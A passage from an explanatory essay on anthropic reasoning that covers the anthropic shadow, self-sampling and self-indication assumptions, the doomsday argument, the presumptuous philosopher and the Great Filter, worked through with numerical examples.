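The factor is large only for very deadly events. Thomas defines a potentially omnicidal event as one with a 10% chance of permanently ending life, so q is 9/10. For such events, f<sub>0</sub> is at most about 11% higher than f, so even the full correction would barely change the estimate.

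### Survival as the base rate

Thomas sums up his position in three claims:

- **(A)** The long survival of life is evidence that potentially omnicidal events are rare.
- **(B)** *Given* that life has survived so long, the observed frequency is evidence for a true rate somewhat higher than that frequency.
- **(C)** These two effects cancel out, so the whole record is evidence for a true rate close to the observed one.

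He thinks that the literature on the shadow concentrates on (B) and overlooks (A).

Suppose that life on a planet has lasted 55 periods, five of which had an eruption, and that life has a 1/10 chance of surviving each eruption. The observed frequency is 1/11. The table compares the hypothesis that this is the true chance with the hypothesis that the true chance is 1/2:

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Chance it favours |
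|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all 55 periods | 0.9% | About 5 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 1/11, by 1.7 trillion to 1 |
| Five eruptions, given that life survived | 0.02% | 18% | 1/2, by about 900 to 1 |
| Both together | About 2 in a million | About 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> | 1/11, by 1.9 billion to 1 |

The middle row shows the effect in (B). Among survivors, five eruptions are about 900 times as probable if the chance is 1/2. But survival favours the lower chance by a much greater ratio. The net result is 1.9 billion to 1 in favour of the lower chance, exactly what someone would get from seeing five heads in 55 coin flips. A longer history with the same frequency of eruptions would strengthen (B), but it would strengthen (A) more.

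Thomas calls the mistake *base-rate neglect*, which means judging a hypothesis by new evidence while ignoring how probable it was beforehand. He illustrates it with a medical test that misses fewer than 1 in 100 people who have a disease. A negative result is strong evidence that a patient is healthy, but if the disease was likely enough beforehand, the patient is probably still sick. Suppose that 9,990 of 10,000 patients with certain symptoms have the disease, and the test misses 1% of them but clears everyone who is healthy. About 100 sick patients and 10 healthy ones will test negative, so someone who tests negative is still about 91% likely to be sick.

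In the eruption case, people who know that life has long survived should already be confident that eruptions are very rare. When they learn that eruptions happened in one period in eleven, they should raise their estimate, but only to about 1/11. Answering 1/2 is the same mistake as telling the patient not to worry. The order in which people learn the facts doesn't matter, because if they learn the frequency first, they estimate about 1/11 and have no reason to change it when they learn that life survived. Thomas makes the same criticism of published limits on the natural extinction rate and on vacuum decay.

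Thomas extends the argument to events that are certain to kill. Ćirković and colleagues thought the historical record gave no basis for confidence about such events. Here, before Jack looks at any rocks, he knows that there were no eruptions, because he knows that he is the nth Earthling. Thomas says Jack should be confident that P is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low, but only because no chance can be lower than zero. The same is true of an estimate of zero for the chance of heads on a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

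### Why the count is enough

The effects balance because of how the causes are arranged. The chance of an eruption influences whether there are people today, but only by influencing how many eruptions there were:

chance of an eruption → eruptions that happened → people alive today

Someone who knows the middle link in a chain learns nothing more about the first link from the last. Crisford points out that this is a general fact about probability and isn't specific to observers.

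A larger set of planets shows how this fits with the bias on the original 1,000. Suppose 1,000 planets each have a 1/2 chance of an eruption in a single period, and another 1,000 each have a 1/10 chance. As before, people have a 1/10 chance of surviving an eruption.

| What happened | Planets with chance 1/2 | Planets with chance 1/10 | Share with chance 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eruption | 500 | 100 | 5/6 |
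| Eruption, and people survived | 50 | 10 | 5/6 |
| No eruption | 500 | 900 | 5/14 |

The eruptions wipe out nine in ten of the affected populations in both groups, so high-chance planets still make up 5/6 of the planets with survivors of an eruption. A geologist who finds ash should be 5/6 confident of living on a high-chance planet. An outsider who could see every planet, including the dead ones, would assign the same probability to any planet that had an eruption. Geologists on planets without eruptions don't need to correct for survival either, because eruptions killed no one there.

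The bias in the original example appears when we group planets by their true chance and average the geologists' estimates within each group. Real geologists cannot do that, because the true chance is what they are trying to estimate. They can only compare themselves with people who have the same record, and within that group the survivors are not a misleading sample.

This argument assumes that people know about every eruption. If erosion has destroyed some of the evidence, survival does give them extra information, because it makes it less likely that they have missed many eruptions. In this model, that would lower their estimate of the chance, which is the opposite of the correction the 2010 paper recommends.

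The argument also assumes that the chance of an eruption affects life in no other way and that the two share no hidden cause. For example, if a planet's internal heat both drove eruptions and helped keep the surface habitable, the existence of people would be some evidence of a hot interior, and so of a higher chance of eruptions. That would be a reason to adjust the estimate, but a geological one, and a Martian would have to make the same adjustment.

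### Checking the many-disaster model

The more general model that Ćirković and colleagues sketched in 2010 turns out to support Thomas. In that model, α is the chance of a disaster on each of N occasions, β is the chance that a disaster kills all observers, and k is the number of disasters that survivors find in their past. With every combination of α and β equally likely at the start, and the paper's slip corrected, the posterior is

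$$P(\alpha, \beta \mid k, \text{observers}) = \left[(N+1)\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}\right]\times\left[(k+1)(1-\beta)^k\right]$$

The first bracket contains only α and the second only β. The first is the posterior for a coin's chance of heads after k heads in N flips, starting from a uniform prior. Its mean is (k + 1)/(N + 2). Survivors can therefore estimate how often disasters happen without adjusting for how deadly they are.

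The paper's formula uses the probability that observers exist *and* find k disasters, so it already counts their existence as evidence. Taking existence for granted, as Carter recommended, would have required dividing by (1 − αβ)<sup>N</sup>, the probability that any observers remain, and the formula would then no longer separate into two parts. For any given α above zero, a record without disasters would favour a high β, because the deadlier disasters are, the larger the share of survivors who have never had one. Yet the paper reports that such a record leaves the distribution for β flat, which is correct only if existence counts as evidence.

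The computer simulation proposed by Ćirković and colleagues therefore need not show a bias in the survivors' estimates. Observers who had four quiet periods on planets with α fixed at 0.5 and β at 0.9 were in far more danger than their history suggested. But if the simulated planets had values of α and β spread evenly from 0 to 1, α would average 1/6 on the planets of survivors who had four quiet periods, which is the same average that the formula would give them. Some of these survivors would still be on very dangerous planets, just as some people who get four tails in a row are flipping a fair coin.

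They learn nothing about β from a clean record, because the second bracket then equals 1 for every value of β. After 100 quiet periods, their average estimate is 1/102 for α and still 1/2 for β, so they would put the chance of extinction in the next period at 1/204, or about 0.5%. Even if they assumed that every disaster would be fatal, this figure would only double, because extinction would still require a disaster.

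These numbers depend on the assumption that all values of α and β were equally likely beforehand. Thomas claims only that a long record will bring people's estimates close to the observed frequency, if they did not rule it out at the start. With a short record, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. The Toba example covers just one period, and a single quiet period lowers the average estimate of α only from 1/2 to 1/3.

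## Reasoning as if one were a random observer

Crisford and Thomas defended survival as evidence mainly with ordinary probability theory. But survival also involves *self-locating evidence*, which is information about who, where or when one is, rather than what the world is like. Philosophers have proposed general rules for handling such evidence, and a defender of the anthropic shadow might hope that one of them would restore it. The best known is the self-sampling assumption, which Bostrom defended in *Anthropic Bias*. Under this rule, one should reason as if one were "a random sample from the set of ...".

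Under Bostrom's rule, the probability that someone should assign to having a given property, supposing some hypothesis about the world is true, is the fraction of observers in the class who would have it. The rule only sets this probability, and Bostrom doesn't think that a lottery assigned people to their lives.

His simplest example is a world that consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this, but none can see the outside of their own cell. Most people agree that each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell.

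One defence of that answer is that if all hundred prisoners bet on blue, ninety would win. Bostrom admits that this isn't enough, because a list telling each prisoner by name how to bet could make them all win, though nobody in the dungeon could know which list was right. His better argument is that the prisoners all have the same evidence, so they should presumably be equally confident. If their confidence were anything other than 90%, an outsider could offer them bets on which they were certain to lose money as a group.

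The philosopher John Leslie imagines that three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 others receive them in a later century. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one. *Antropocentric Bias*, a critique of Bostrom's approach, replaces the people with coloured balls and finds that the intuition still holds, since a ball probably comes from the larger group too. So the example may illustrate ordinary sampling more than anything peculiar to observers.

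Bostrom also argues that cosmology needs a rule like this. In a large enough universe, random processes will produce every possible human observation somewhere, if only in a brain emitted by a black hole with false memories of reading a telescope. Suppose one theory puts the temperature of the universe's background radiation at 2.7 kelvin, the value astronomers measure, and another puts it at 3.1. Someone observes 2.7 under both theories, so the fact that *someone* does favours neither. Self-sampling explains why astronomers nevertheless have evidence for 2.7. Almost everyone who takes the measurement gets 2.7 if the first theory is true, but only a few deluded or oddly placed observers do if the second is.

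### When the number of observers is uncertain

The dungeon holds a hundred prisoners whatever the colours of their cells, but extinction changes how many people there are. Bostrom illustrates a varying population with a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white one. The rooms are dark at first, and each man knows how the machine works.

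In the dark, a man who follows the self-sampling assumption thinks heads and tails are equally likely. Then the light comes on and he sees that his beard is black. He was certain to see this if the coin landed tails, but had only a 1/2 chance if it landed heads, so his probability for tails rises to 2/3.

When the man discovers that his beard is black, he should become less confident that the coin landed heads, even if he feels he has learned nothing because there would be a man with a black beard either way. A white beard would have proved that the coin landed heads. If one possible discovery would make him more confident of heads, the other has to make him less confident, or his beliefs are incoherent.

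If the machine would have made a rock instead of the second man, the first man's probability for tails stays at 1/2, because he could not have found himself to be a rock. His answer depends on what would have been in the other room, even though he knows he isn't in it. This is why the rule needs a *reference class*, the group of observers from which one reasons as if randomly picked. The class includes men with white beards but not rocks. Bostrom's borderline cases include chimpanzees, Neanderthals, superintelligent computers and people who have never heard of the experiment.

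The choice of reference class makes no difference in the dungeon. If polar bears took over ten of the blue cells, the human prisoners would put the chance that their cell was blue at 80/90 whether or not bears counted as observers, because they would know they were not bears. The choice matters when the hypotheses imply different numbers of observers, as hypotheses about extinction usually do.

### The doomsday argument

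When self-sampling is applied to everyone who will ever live, being born early is evidence that the total number of people will be small. Suppose that humanity will total either 1 billion or 1 trillion people, with equal probability, and that someone learns they are the 500-millionth person to be born. The chance of having that birth rank is one in a billion if the smaller total is right and one in a trillion if the larger is. The rank therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, raising its probability from 50% to 99.9%.

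Carter first thought of this doomsday argument but didn't publish it. Leslie, who had heard rumours of it, set it out in print in 1989. He reasoned that people should regard their place in history as fairly typical unless they have evidence otherwise, and that anyone alive today would be an extraordinarily early human if the species went on to fill the galaxy.

The argument's result depends on the prior, so it doesn't by itself show that extinction is near. Bostrom uses more realistic totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people, with about 60 billion born so far. If the smaller total has a prior of 5%, taking birth rank into account raises the probability to about 98%. If the prior is one in a million, the probability rises only to about one in a thousand. Even a small total doesn't have to mean early extinction, since a much smaller population could last for a very long time. Leslie hoped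 that the argument would persuade people to work harder at reducing the dangers.

Bostrom reports meeting more than a hundred objections to the argument. He thinks the argument ultimately fails, but that most of the quick refutations fail too. One of the more serious objections concerns other civilizations. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* gives a version in which the universe is infinite and every civilization tosses a fair coin when its population reaches 200 billion. Heads destroys it, while tails lets it continue until 200 trillion people have lived. Nearly everyone then belongs to a long-lived civilization, so people who don't know their birth rank should favour a long future by 1,000 to 1. Learning that they are among the first 200 billion shifts the odds by the same factor in the other direction, back to the even odds of the coin toss.

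That is right as far as it goes, but people in this story already know that half of all civilizations die early. We don't know the fraction. If it is x, the average civilization has 200 billion × (x + 1,000(1 − x)) members, and 200 billion of them are early. A random person is therefore early with probability

$$P(\text{early} \mid x) = \frac{1}{x + 1000(1-x)} = \frac{1}{1000 - 999x}$$

This rises from 1/1,000 if no civilizations die early to 1 if they all do. Finding oneself early is therefore evidence that early extinction is common, which makes it more probable for one's own civilization. How much more depends on what one believed about x. Everyone in this table starts with a 50% probability that their own civilization will die early:

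| Belief about x beforehand | Probability of early extinction afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exactly half of civilizations die early | 50% |
| x is probably near one half, with density 6x(1 − x) | 66% |
| Every value of x is equally likely | 86% |
| x is probably near 0 or 1, with density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))) | 97% |
| Either all of them die early or none do | 99.9% |

The familiar 1,000 to 1 figure appears in the last row and depends on an extreme assumption. The reply supports a weaker doomsday argument, whose strength depends on opinions about civilizations that nobody has observed.

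In *Apocalypse Now?*, Simpson (2016) also allows for uncertainty about the sizes of other civilizations and estimates a 0.2% risk of global catastrophe per year, or about 18% per century. Simpson designed this version to give the same result under the self-indication assumption, which exactly cancels the simple version of the argument.

### Choosing the class, and the moment

The doomsday argument also depends on who belongs in the reference class. Leslie thought people could choose the class to suit their question, but some choices are absurd. If the class is everyone born on the same day as you or later, you are among its first members, and you will be typical only if humanity ends almost at once. Leslie answered that the prior probability of such a sudden end is tiny, so no alarming conclusion follows.

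Bostrom replies that no single prior can make up for a badly chosen reference class. Suppose someone thinks that humanity has a 25% chance of dying out before 2100, and that some people will know who discovered the structure of DNA for exactly as long as humanity exists. The class of all humans and the class of people with that knowledge give different posteriors for the same event, and they can't both be right.

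Simpson sees no problem in having many classes. He was born at about 56° north, and the number of people born further south is a reasonable guide to how many were born further north, whether he counts Britons, Europeans or everyone. The method goes wrong only if he draws a class's boundary after noticing that he is close to it, as when someone predicts an imminent apocalypse because few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons. This is good advice for estimating the size of a class, but it doesn't settle which class to use when two of them will end on the same day.

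In a later chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom gives his own solution, which replaces observers with *observer-moments*, brief stretches of an observer's life. People can be unsure what time it is as well as who they are. In his example, the only person who ever exists spends two hours in one room and then one hour in another, and has such severe amnesia that he can't tell how long he has been in the room. At any moment he should be 2/3 confident that he is in the first room. Under the *strong self-sampling assumption*, one reasons as if one's present observer-moment were picked at random from all those in its reference class.

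This allows the reference class to change over time. When the light comes on in the machine's room, the man with the black beard may decide that his class now contains only moments at which someone knows he has a black beard. Both results of the coin toss would produce such moments, and the class contains no others, so he keeps the probability of tails at 1/2. This removes the shift in probability that the doomsday argument depends on. Bostrom claims only that this choice of class is permissible, so anyone who accepts the doomsday argument can keep the wider class.

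He does limit how narrow the class can be. Suppose two equally probable theories both predict three people in separate rooms. The first predicts two black beards and one white, and the second predicts one black and two white. If all three people are in the class, someone who finds that they have a black beard should give the first theory a probability of 2/3. But if the class contained only moments that felt exactly like the present one, both theories could guarantee such a moment, and the beard would not be evidence for either. The measured temperature of the background radiation would also be useless as evidence, for the same reason.

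### Survival on a single planet

In the two-period example, where a supervolcano may end life after period one, someone who follows the self-sampling assumption and doesn't yet know which period it is gives each kind of planet a probability of 1/2. They then work out how likely they would be to find themselves in period two:

| | Dangerous planet | Safe planet |
|---|---|---|
| Life reaches period two | 1/2 | 9/10 |
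| If it does, chance of being the second of the two observers | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of being in period two | 1/4 | 9/20 |

Averaging the bottom row gives a 7/20 chance of being in period two. (The forum comment from which the example comes has 4/5 here, a misprint that doesn't affect its final answer.) The probability that the planet is dangerous is then

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{period two}) = \frac{\frac12 \times \frac14}{\frac{7}{20}} = \frac{5}{14} \approx 0.36$$

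This is the plain Bayesian answer. The middle row is the same for both planets, so it cancels out, leaving only the difference in their chances of survival. Under self-sampling, survival is therefore evidence of safety, even though nobody could have found themselves in period two after an extinction.

The observer in period one reaches a gloomier conclusion. A random observer has a 3/4 probability of being in period one on the dangerous planet, where there is often no second observer, and an 11/20 probability on the safe one. Finding oneself in period one therefore raises the probability that the planet is dangerous from 1/2 to 15/26, or about 0.58, before the volcano has had any chance to erupt. This is a very small version of the doomsday argument.

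Both effects appear together if there can be a third period. Suppose that the volcano has the same chance of ending life after period two as it had after period one, and that the world ends after period three in any case. If life reaches period two on the dangerous planet, there is a 1/2 chance that there will be two observers in all and a 1/2 chance that there will be three. The chance of being the second is then

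$$\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac13=\frac{5}{12}$$

On the safe planet it is

$$\frac{1}{10}\times\frac12+\frac{9}{10}\times\frac13=\frac{7}{20}$$

Multiplying each by the chance that life gets to period two gives 5/24 for the dangerous planet and 63/200 for the safe one. The posterior is

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{period two}) = \frac{5/24}{5/24+63/200} = \frac{125}{314} \approx 0.40$$

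An observer in period two is therefore less reassured than before, which could be mistaken for a partial anthropic shadow. Splitting the odds of danger to safety into two factors shows where the difference comes from:

$$\frac{125}{189} = \frac{5}{9} \times \frac{25}{21}$$

The first factor, 5/9, is the whole effect of having survived period one and is the same as in the two-period example. The second, 5/12 divided by 7/20, arises because the safe planet is more likely to have a third observer, which makes being the second slightly less probable there.

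Changing one risk at a time confirms this. If the two planets differed only in the risk after period one, the answer would go back to 5/14, or about 0.36. If they differed only in the risk after period two, the second factor alone would raise the probability of danger to 25/46, or about 0.54. The gap between 0.36 and 0.40 therefore comes from people who may live later. Philip Trammell, who posted the example, gives the same explanation.

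A long history of survival can easily outweigh the doomsday effect. Suppose either planet could last indefinitely, with the same risk after every period. Surviving ten of these risks favours the safe planet by about 357 to 1, while the doomsday effect favours the dangerous planet by only about 1.4 to 1. The doomsday effect therefore raises the probability of danger from 0.3% to 0.4%. The effect can be far larger if a safe world would have an enormous future population, as in the case of a billion or a trillion people. But it still comes from comparing ourselves with people who may live later, and is not evidence about catastrophes missing from the geological record.

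A narrower reference class doesn't restore the shadow here either. Bostrom concedes that existence counts against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers, and this also applies within a reference class. If someone in period two counts only period-two observers, the chance that there would be any was 1/2 if the planet is dangerous and 9/10 if it is safe. The probability that the planet is dangerous is therefore 5/14, whether or not there can be a third period. On a single planet, narrowing the class in this way removes the doomsday effect but keeps the evidence from survival.

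### Choosing the time first

Self-sampling in effect picks a world first and then an observer in it. Trammell describes a rule that reverses the order and does keep the answer at 1/2. It first picks a time, with periods one and two equally likely, and then a world that has an observer at that time, with the dangerous and safe planets still equally probable. If several observers were alive then, it would lastly pick one of them.

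Anyone in period two would then still put the probability of danger at 1/2, because the rule includes only worlds that got that far. The same holds after ten periods or a million. Carter's practice of taking the existence of observers for granted gives the same number in this example, and the time-first rule is one way to turn that practice into a procedure for picking a random observer. Trammell considers the rule closer in spirit to self-sampling than to self-indication, but adds, "I don't think anyone endorses it."

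If the experiment ran 100 times with a dangerous planet and 100 times with a safe one, life would reach period two about 50 times in the first group and 90 times in the second. Someone who knew only that they were in period two of one of these runs would have good reason to put the chance of danger at 50 in 140, or 5/14. To get 1/2, they would have to give each surviving dangerous planet 1.8 times as much weight as each surviving safe one. That would exactly cancel the evidence that survival provides, and it is hard to see why anyone would do it.

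## Counting one's existence in favour of more observers

Bostrom's machine makes two men if its coin lands heads and one if it lands tails. A man who follows the self-sampling assumption wakes in the dark thinking that heads and tails are equally likely. Under the *self-indication assumption*, however, your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. Heads produces twice as many men as tails, so a man who follows this assumption gives heads a probability of 2/3 while he is still in the dark.

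When the light comes on and he sees that his beard is black, the odds of heads fall by half, just as they do under self-sampling, and he ends up undecided:

| | Probability of heads in the dark | After seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Self-indication | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The last answer is 1/2 because there is exactly one man with a black beard whichever way the coin lands. In general, the assumption amounts to counting the people who have all of your evidence and ignoring everyone else. If world *w* has prior probability P(*w*), contains *n* people with your evidence and has *r* people in your reference class, the two rules are

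$$\text{self-indication: } P(w)\times n \qquad\qquad \text{self-sampling: } P(w)\times \frac{n}{r}$$

In each case, dividing by the total over all worlds gives the posterior. Since *r* appears only under self-sampling, someone who uses self-indication doesn't need to choose a reference class. The man with the black beard assigns heads a probability of 1/2 whether the other room would have held a man, a chimpanzee or a rock.

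The assumption also cancels the doomsday argument. Suppose again that humanity will total either 1 billion or 1 trillion people, with equal probability. Your existence favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1. Learning that you are the 500-millionth person then favours the smaller total by the same ratio, which returns the probability of each to 50%. The same happens with other totals, because your existence multiplies the relative probability of a total of N people by N, and learning your birth rank divides it by N.

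Bostrom traces this reply to the philosopher Dennis Dieks, who used something like it in 1992. Kopf and colleagues proved two years later that the cancellation is exact, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found it independently. Bostrom objects that anyone who adopts the assumption just to escape the doomsday argument is begging the question, so the assumption needs other support.

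### Reasons to accept it

The physicist Ken Olum is among those who support this reasoning. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation*, he imagines a letter inviting you to join an experiment with thousands of participants. The organizers will form equal numbers of groups of 10 and groups of 1,000. You should be about 99% confident of landing in a large group, since 1,000 of every 1,010 participants do. All of these groups exist, but Olum holds that people should also count observers who merely might have existed. If he is right, you should be just as confident of landing in a large group when the organizers toss a coin and form only one group, of 10 or of 1,000.

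A forum post, *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists*, describes the assumption as simply the result of applying Bayes's theorem to your own existence. It credits the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with pointing out that many of the assumption's oddest results follow from arguments that are very hard to fault.

One argument of this kind starts with a version of Bostrom's machine that always makes both men. They wait in the dark for an hour. Then, if the coin landed tails, the machine painlessly kills the man with the white beard. During that hour, each man should consider four possibilities equally likely: heads or tails, with a black or a white beard. If he is still alive afterwards, he can rule out tails with a white beard. Heads accounts for two of the three remaining possibilities, so its probability is 2/3.

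Someone who follows self-sampling agrees with this answer, because there were two men whichever way the coin landed. But the same person answers 1/2 if the white-bearded man never lived. It is odd that an hour of somebody else's life, now over, makes so much difference. A defender of self-sampling can reply that the survivor might have turned out to be the dead man, who was real, but could not have turned out to be a man who never existed. That reply has some force, but it makes the answer depend on people whom the survivor knows he is not.

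### The two planets again

In the two-period example, the self-indication assumption gives the same answers as a headcount. Across 100 runs with a dangerous planet and 100 with a safe one, the average numbers of observers are:

| | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous planets | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 100 safe planets | 100 | 90 | 190 |

Someone who doesn't yet know which period it is gives the dangerous planet a probability of 150/340, or 15/34, which is about 0.44. This is already below 1/2 because dangerous planets have fewer people on them. The chance of being in period two is then 1/3 on a dangerous planet (50 of 150 observers) and 9/19 on a safe one (90 of 190). An observer who learns that it is period two therefore calculates

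$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{period two}) = \frac{\frac{15}{34}\times\frac13}{\frac{15}{34}\times\frac13+\frac{19}{34}\times\frac{9}{19}} = \frac{5}{14}$$

Self-sampling gives the same 5/14, starting from 1/2. So survival is evidence of safety under both rules, and neither produces an anthropic shadow.

Self-sampling and self-indication differ in period one. Self-sampling gives the dangerous planet a probability of 15/26, while self-indication gives it 100/200, or 1/2, the probability the example started with.

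Self-sampling and self-indication can give very different probabilities. Suppose you are the only person who has ever lived, and a future toss of a fair coin will decide whether a million more people follow you. If those people are in your reference class, self-sampling makes you a million times more confident that nobody will follow than that they will, because you would be such an unusual member of the larger population. Self-indication leaves the probability at 1/2, which is a strong point in its favour for anyone who thinks beliefs should match known chances.

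The two rules' formulas differ only by the factor *r*, so they must give the same posterior whenever all the worlds still possible given the evidence have the same population. In the two-period example, anyone in period two knows that there are two observers in total, so *r* is 2 throughout. Adding a third period breaks the agreement, because the total could then be two or three. Self-sampling gives about 0.40 for the dangerous planet, while self-indication stays at 5/14, because people who may live later don't change the number of observers in period two. The disagreement is therefore about the sizes of the populations that remain possible, not about whether surviving a past danger counts as evidence.

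### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to self-indication is a thought experiment from Bostrom. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. Both imply a finite universe, one with a trillion trillion observers and the other with a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence so far favours neither, and the physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary because, by self-indication, the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely to be true.

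This seems absurd, and it gets worse if the physicists run their experiment. Even if the evidence favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour the larger by a million to one. Birth rank offset the preference for more observers in the doomsday argument, but it can't do so here because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe.

Defenders of self-indication can point out that self-sampling is just as presumptuous in a slightly different case. Suppose both theories put the Earth at the centre of a finite universe, where we can recognize our position, and differ only in how many observers live further out. Self-indication favours neither theory, since we know that we are not any of those distant observers. But if they belong to our reference class, self-sampling favours the *smaller* universe by a trillion to one, so its followers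 would tell physicists that they needn't run an experiment to decide between the theories.

The philosopher reasons in the same way as the man in the dark, with a trillion in place of two. Anyone who accepts 2/3 for heads therefore needs a reason to reject the same reasoning at larger numbers. Bostrom rejects the philosopher's conclusion, and so concludes that the man should not answer 2/3 either. He notes that if heads had a prior probability of one in a thousand but would create a million people, self-indication would still make everyone in the dark almost certain of heads. This seems wrong to him, because nothing a lone observer sees would conflict with tails.

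The philosopher doesn't have to be completely certain of the self-indication assumption, and a little doubt makes her much less stubborn. Suppose she is 90% confident of self-indication and 10% confident of self-sampling, and the experiment gives the wrong result one time in a million. If the result favours the smaller universe, its probability was about one in a million under self-indication and about one in two under self-sampling. If she treats the two rules as rival hypotheses, her confidence in self-indication should drop to about 1 in 55,000, and she will side with the physicists. This is only a partial defence, because a rule of reasoning isn't quite a hypothesis about the world. She would also still be about 95% confident of the larger universe before the experiment, with no physical evidence.

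### An obstacle ahead

Katja Grace argued in 2010 that an assumption favouring large populations is not good news about extinction, even though it defuses the doomsday argument. Her argument builds on the economist Robin Hanson's idea of the *Great Filter*. Many planets seem suitable for life, yet astronomers see no civilization that has spread visibly across space, so at least one of the steps from dead matter to such a civilization must be extremely hard. The hard step may be behind us, in the origin of life or of intelligence, or it may be ahead.

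Self-indication favours worlds in which many civilizations reach our stage, because those worlds contain more people in our position. In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) concludes that the filter is probably ahead of us. If many civilizations get this far and none visibly spreads, something must usually stop them later.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Take a region with a billion suitable planets and two equally likely hypotheses:

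| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations that reach our stage | 10 | 1 million |
| Chance that each then spreads | 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
| Expected number that spread | 1 | 1 |

Both hypotheses predict an equally quiet sky. Before considering our existence, we would put our chance of spreading at about 5%, the average of our chances under the two hypotheses. But there are 100,000 times as many civilizations like ours under the late filter, so self-indication multiplies its odds by that number, and our chance of spreading falls to about 1 in 500,000.

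In *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, Grace asks why the assumption avoids the original doomsday argument but not this one. The table suggests that the difference is in how many observers share your position. In the original argument, one person has your birth rank however long humanity lasts, so that number is the same on both hypotheses. With the filter, it is 10 civilizations on one hypothesis and a million on the other.

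The conclusion doesn't depend on self-indication alone. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace found that all three principles she examined make extinction more probable than people otherwise think, although self-sampling gives different results for some values of the model's parameters. The third principle, full non-indexical conditioning, means conditioning on the existence of someone with exactly your memories. In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, she argues that large populations at our stage mean small filters in the past, and so large filters in the future.

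Hanson accepted the argument in *Very Bad News* and raised his own estimate of the danger. *SIA won't doom you*, by someone who had at first endorsed the argument, objects that it neglects time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so we should count only civilizations that reach our stage at about this point in cosmic history. Counting this way could change the odds a good deal if the hard steps work by causing delays, but it doesn't remove the effect if a late filter still leaves more civilizations at our stage now. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* records a change from doubt to acceptance.

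Mark Xu and Carl Shulman object on different grounds in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*. They accept that self-indication gives overwhelming reason to reject very large early filters, but argue that a civilization that got past every filter might run vast numbers of simulations of people like us. Self-indication would favour that hypothesis even more strongly than a late filter. They also cite an estimate that scientific uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude. An empty sky is therefore not very surprising even without a late filter, and Grace's argument rests mostly on self-indication.

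Even if Grace is right, her argument gives little reason to think the natural world is dangerous. Few civilizations reach our stage on planets where volcanoes or asteroids usually end life early, so self-indication favours worlds where such disasters are rare. If they were rare before humans appeared, they are presumably still rare now. The obstacle would have to be something that earlier life did not face, such as a technology that every civilization eventually discovers. It need not be fatal, since the sky would also look empty if civilizations chose to stay at home.

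### A universe that fills up

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), the astronomer David Kipping applies self-indication to civilizations that do spread. He models something like a self-copying space probe that moves outwards from galaxy to galaxy and leaves no room for observers like us. If the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, launches from just one galaxy in a million would have filled half the universe by now.

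It is tempting to infer from our existence that launches are even rarer than that. But if launches are rare because civilizations are rare, a universe with very few launches also has very few observers. Kipping assumes that the rate at which civilizations arise is proportional to the launch rate λ. The share of the universe that is still empty is e<sup>−kλ</sup>, where k depends on the probes' speed and the time they have had. The number of observers is then proportional to

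$$\lambda\, e^{-k\lambda}$$

This is largest when kλ = 1, at which point about 63% of the universe (1 − 1/e) is full. With fewer launches there are too few civilizations, and with more there is too little space left for them.

That doesn't make 63% the most probable figure, because we still have to multiply the weighting by a prior. If every tenfold range of launch rates was equally likely beforehand, then after weighting, the filled share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. Even this is a bold conclusion to draw from one's own existence, because it leaves only a 1% chance that less than 1% of the universe is full.

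Kipping adds that counting observers at all times, not just today, would favour high launch rates and a universe that fills quickly. That offers some hope to people searching for other civilizations, but also suggests that the universe may be about to fill up. He warns that this is only a rough scaling argument, since a proper calculation would have to include the birth and death of stars and how long civilizations last.

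### Infinite populations

All of these calculations require a finite number of observers, or at least some way of comparing infinite numbers of them. If the universe contains finitely many observers under one theory and infinitely many under another, self-indication gives the infinite theory a probability of 1, however unlikely it seemed before. Bostrom considers this a decisive objection, because the size of the universe is an open scientific question that nobody can settle by reasoning alone.

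The assumption is then hard to use for comparing one infinite universe with another. Suppose that life survives period one on half of all planets in one infinite universe, and on nine-tenths of them in another. Both have infinitely many observers in period two, so counting them no longer favours the safer universe. Olum deals with infinite populations by counting the observers inside a very large sphere and seeing what happens as the sphere grows. If both universes start with the same density of living planets, this restores the ratio of 5 to 9. But the density of observers also depends on how far apart their planets are. Moving the planets in the first universe closer together could reverse the result, even though life on each of them would be in as much danger as before.

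## Rules that replace both assumptions

Self-sampling requires people to choose a reference class, and self-indication leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem. The statistician Radford Neal, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), dismissed both assumptions as ad hoc. He thought people reasoning about their own existence should condition on all the evidence they have, as statisticians do everywhere else.

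### Conditioning on every memory

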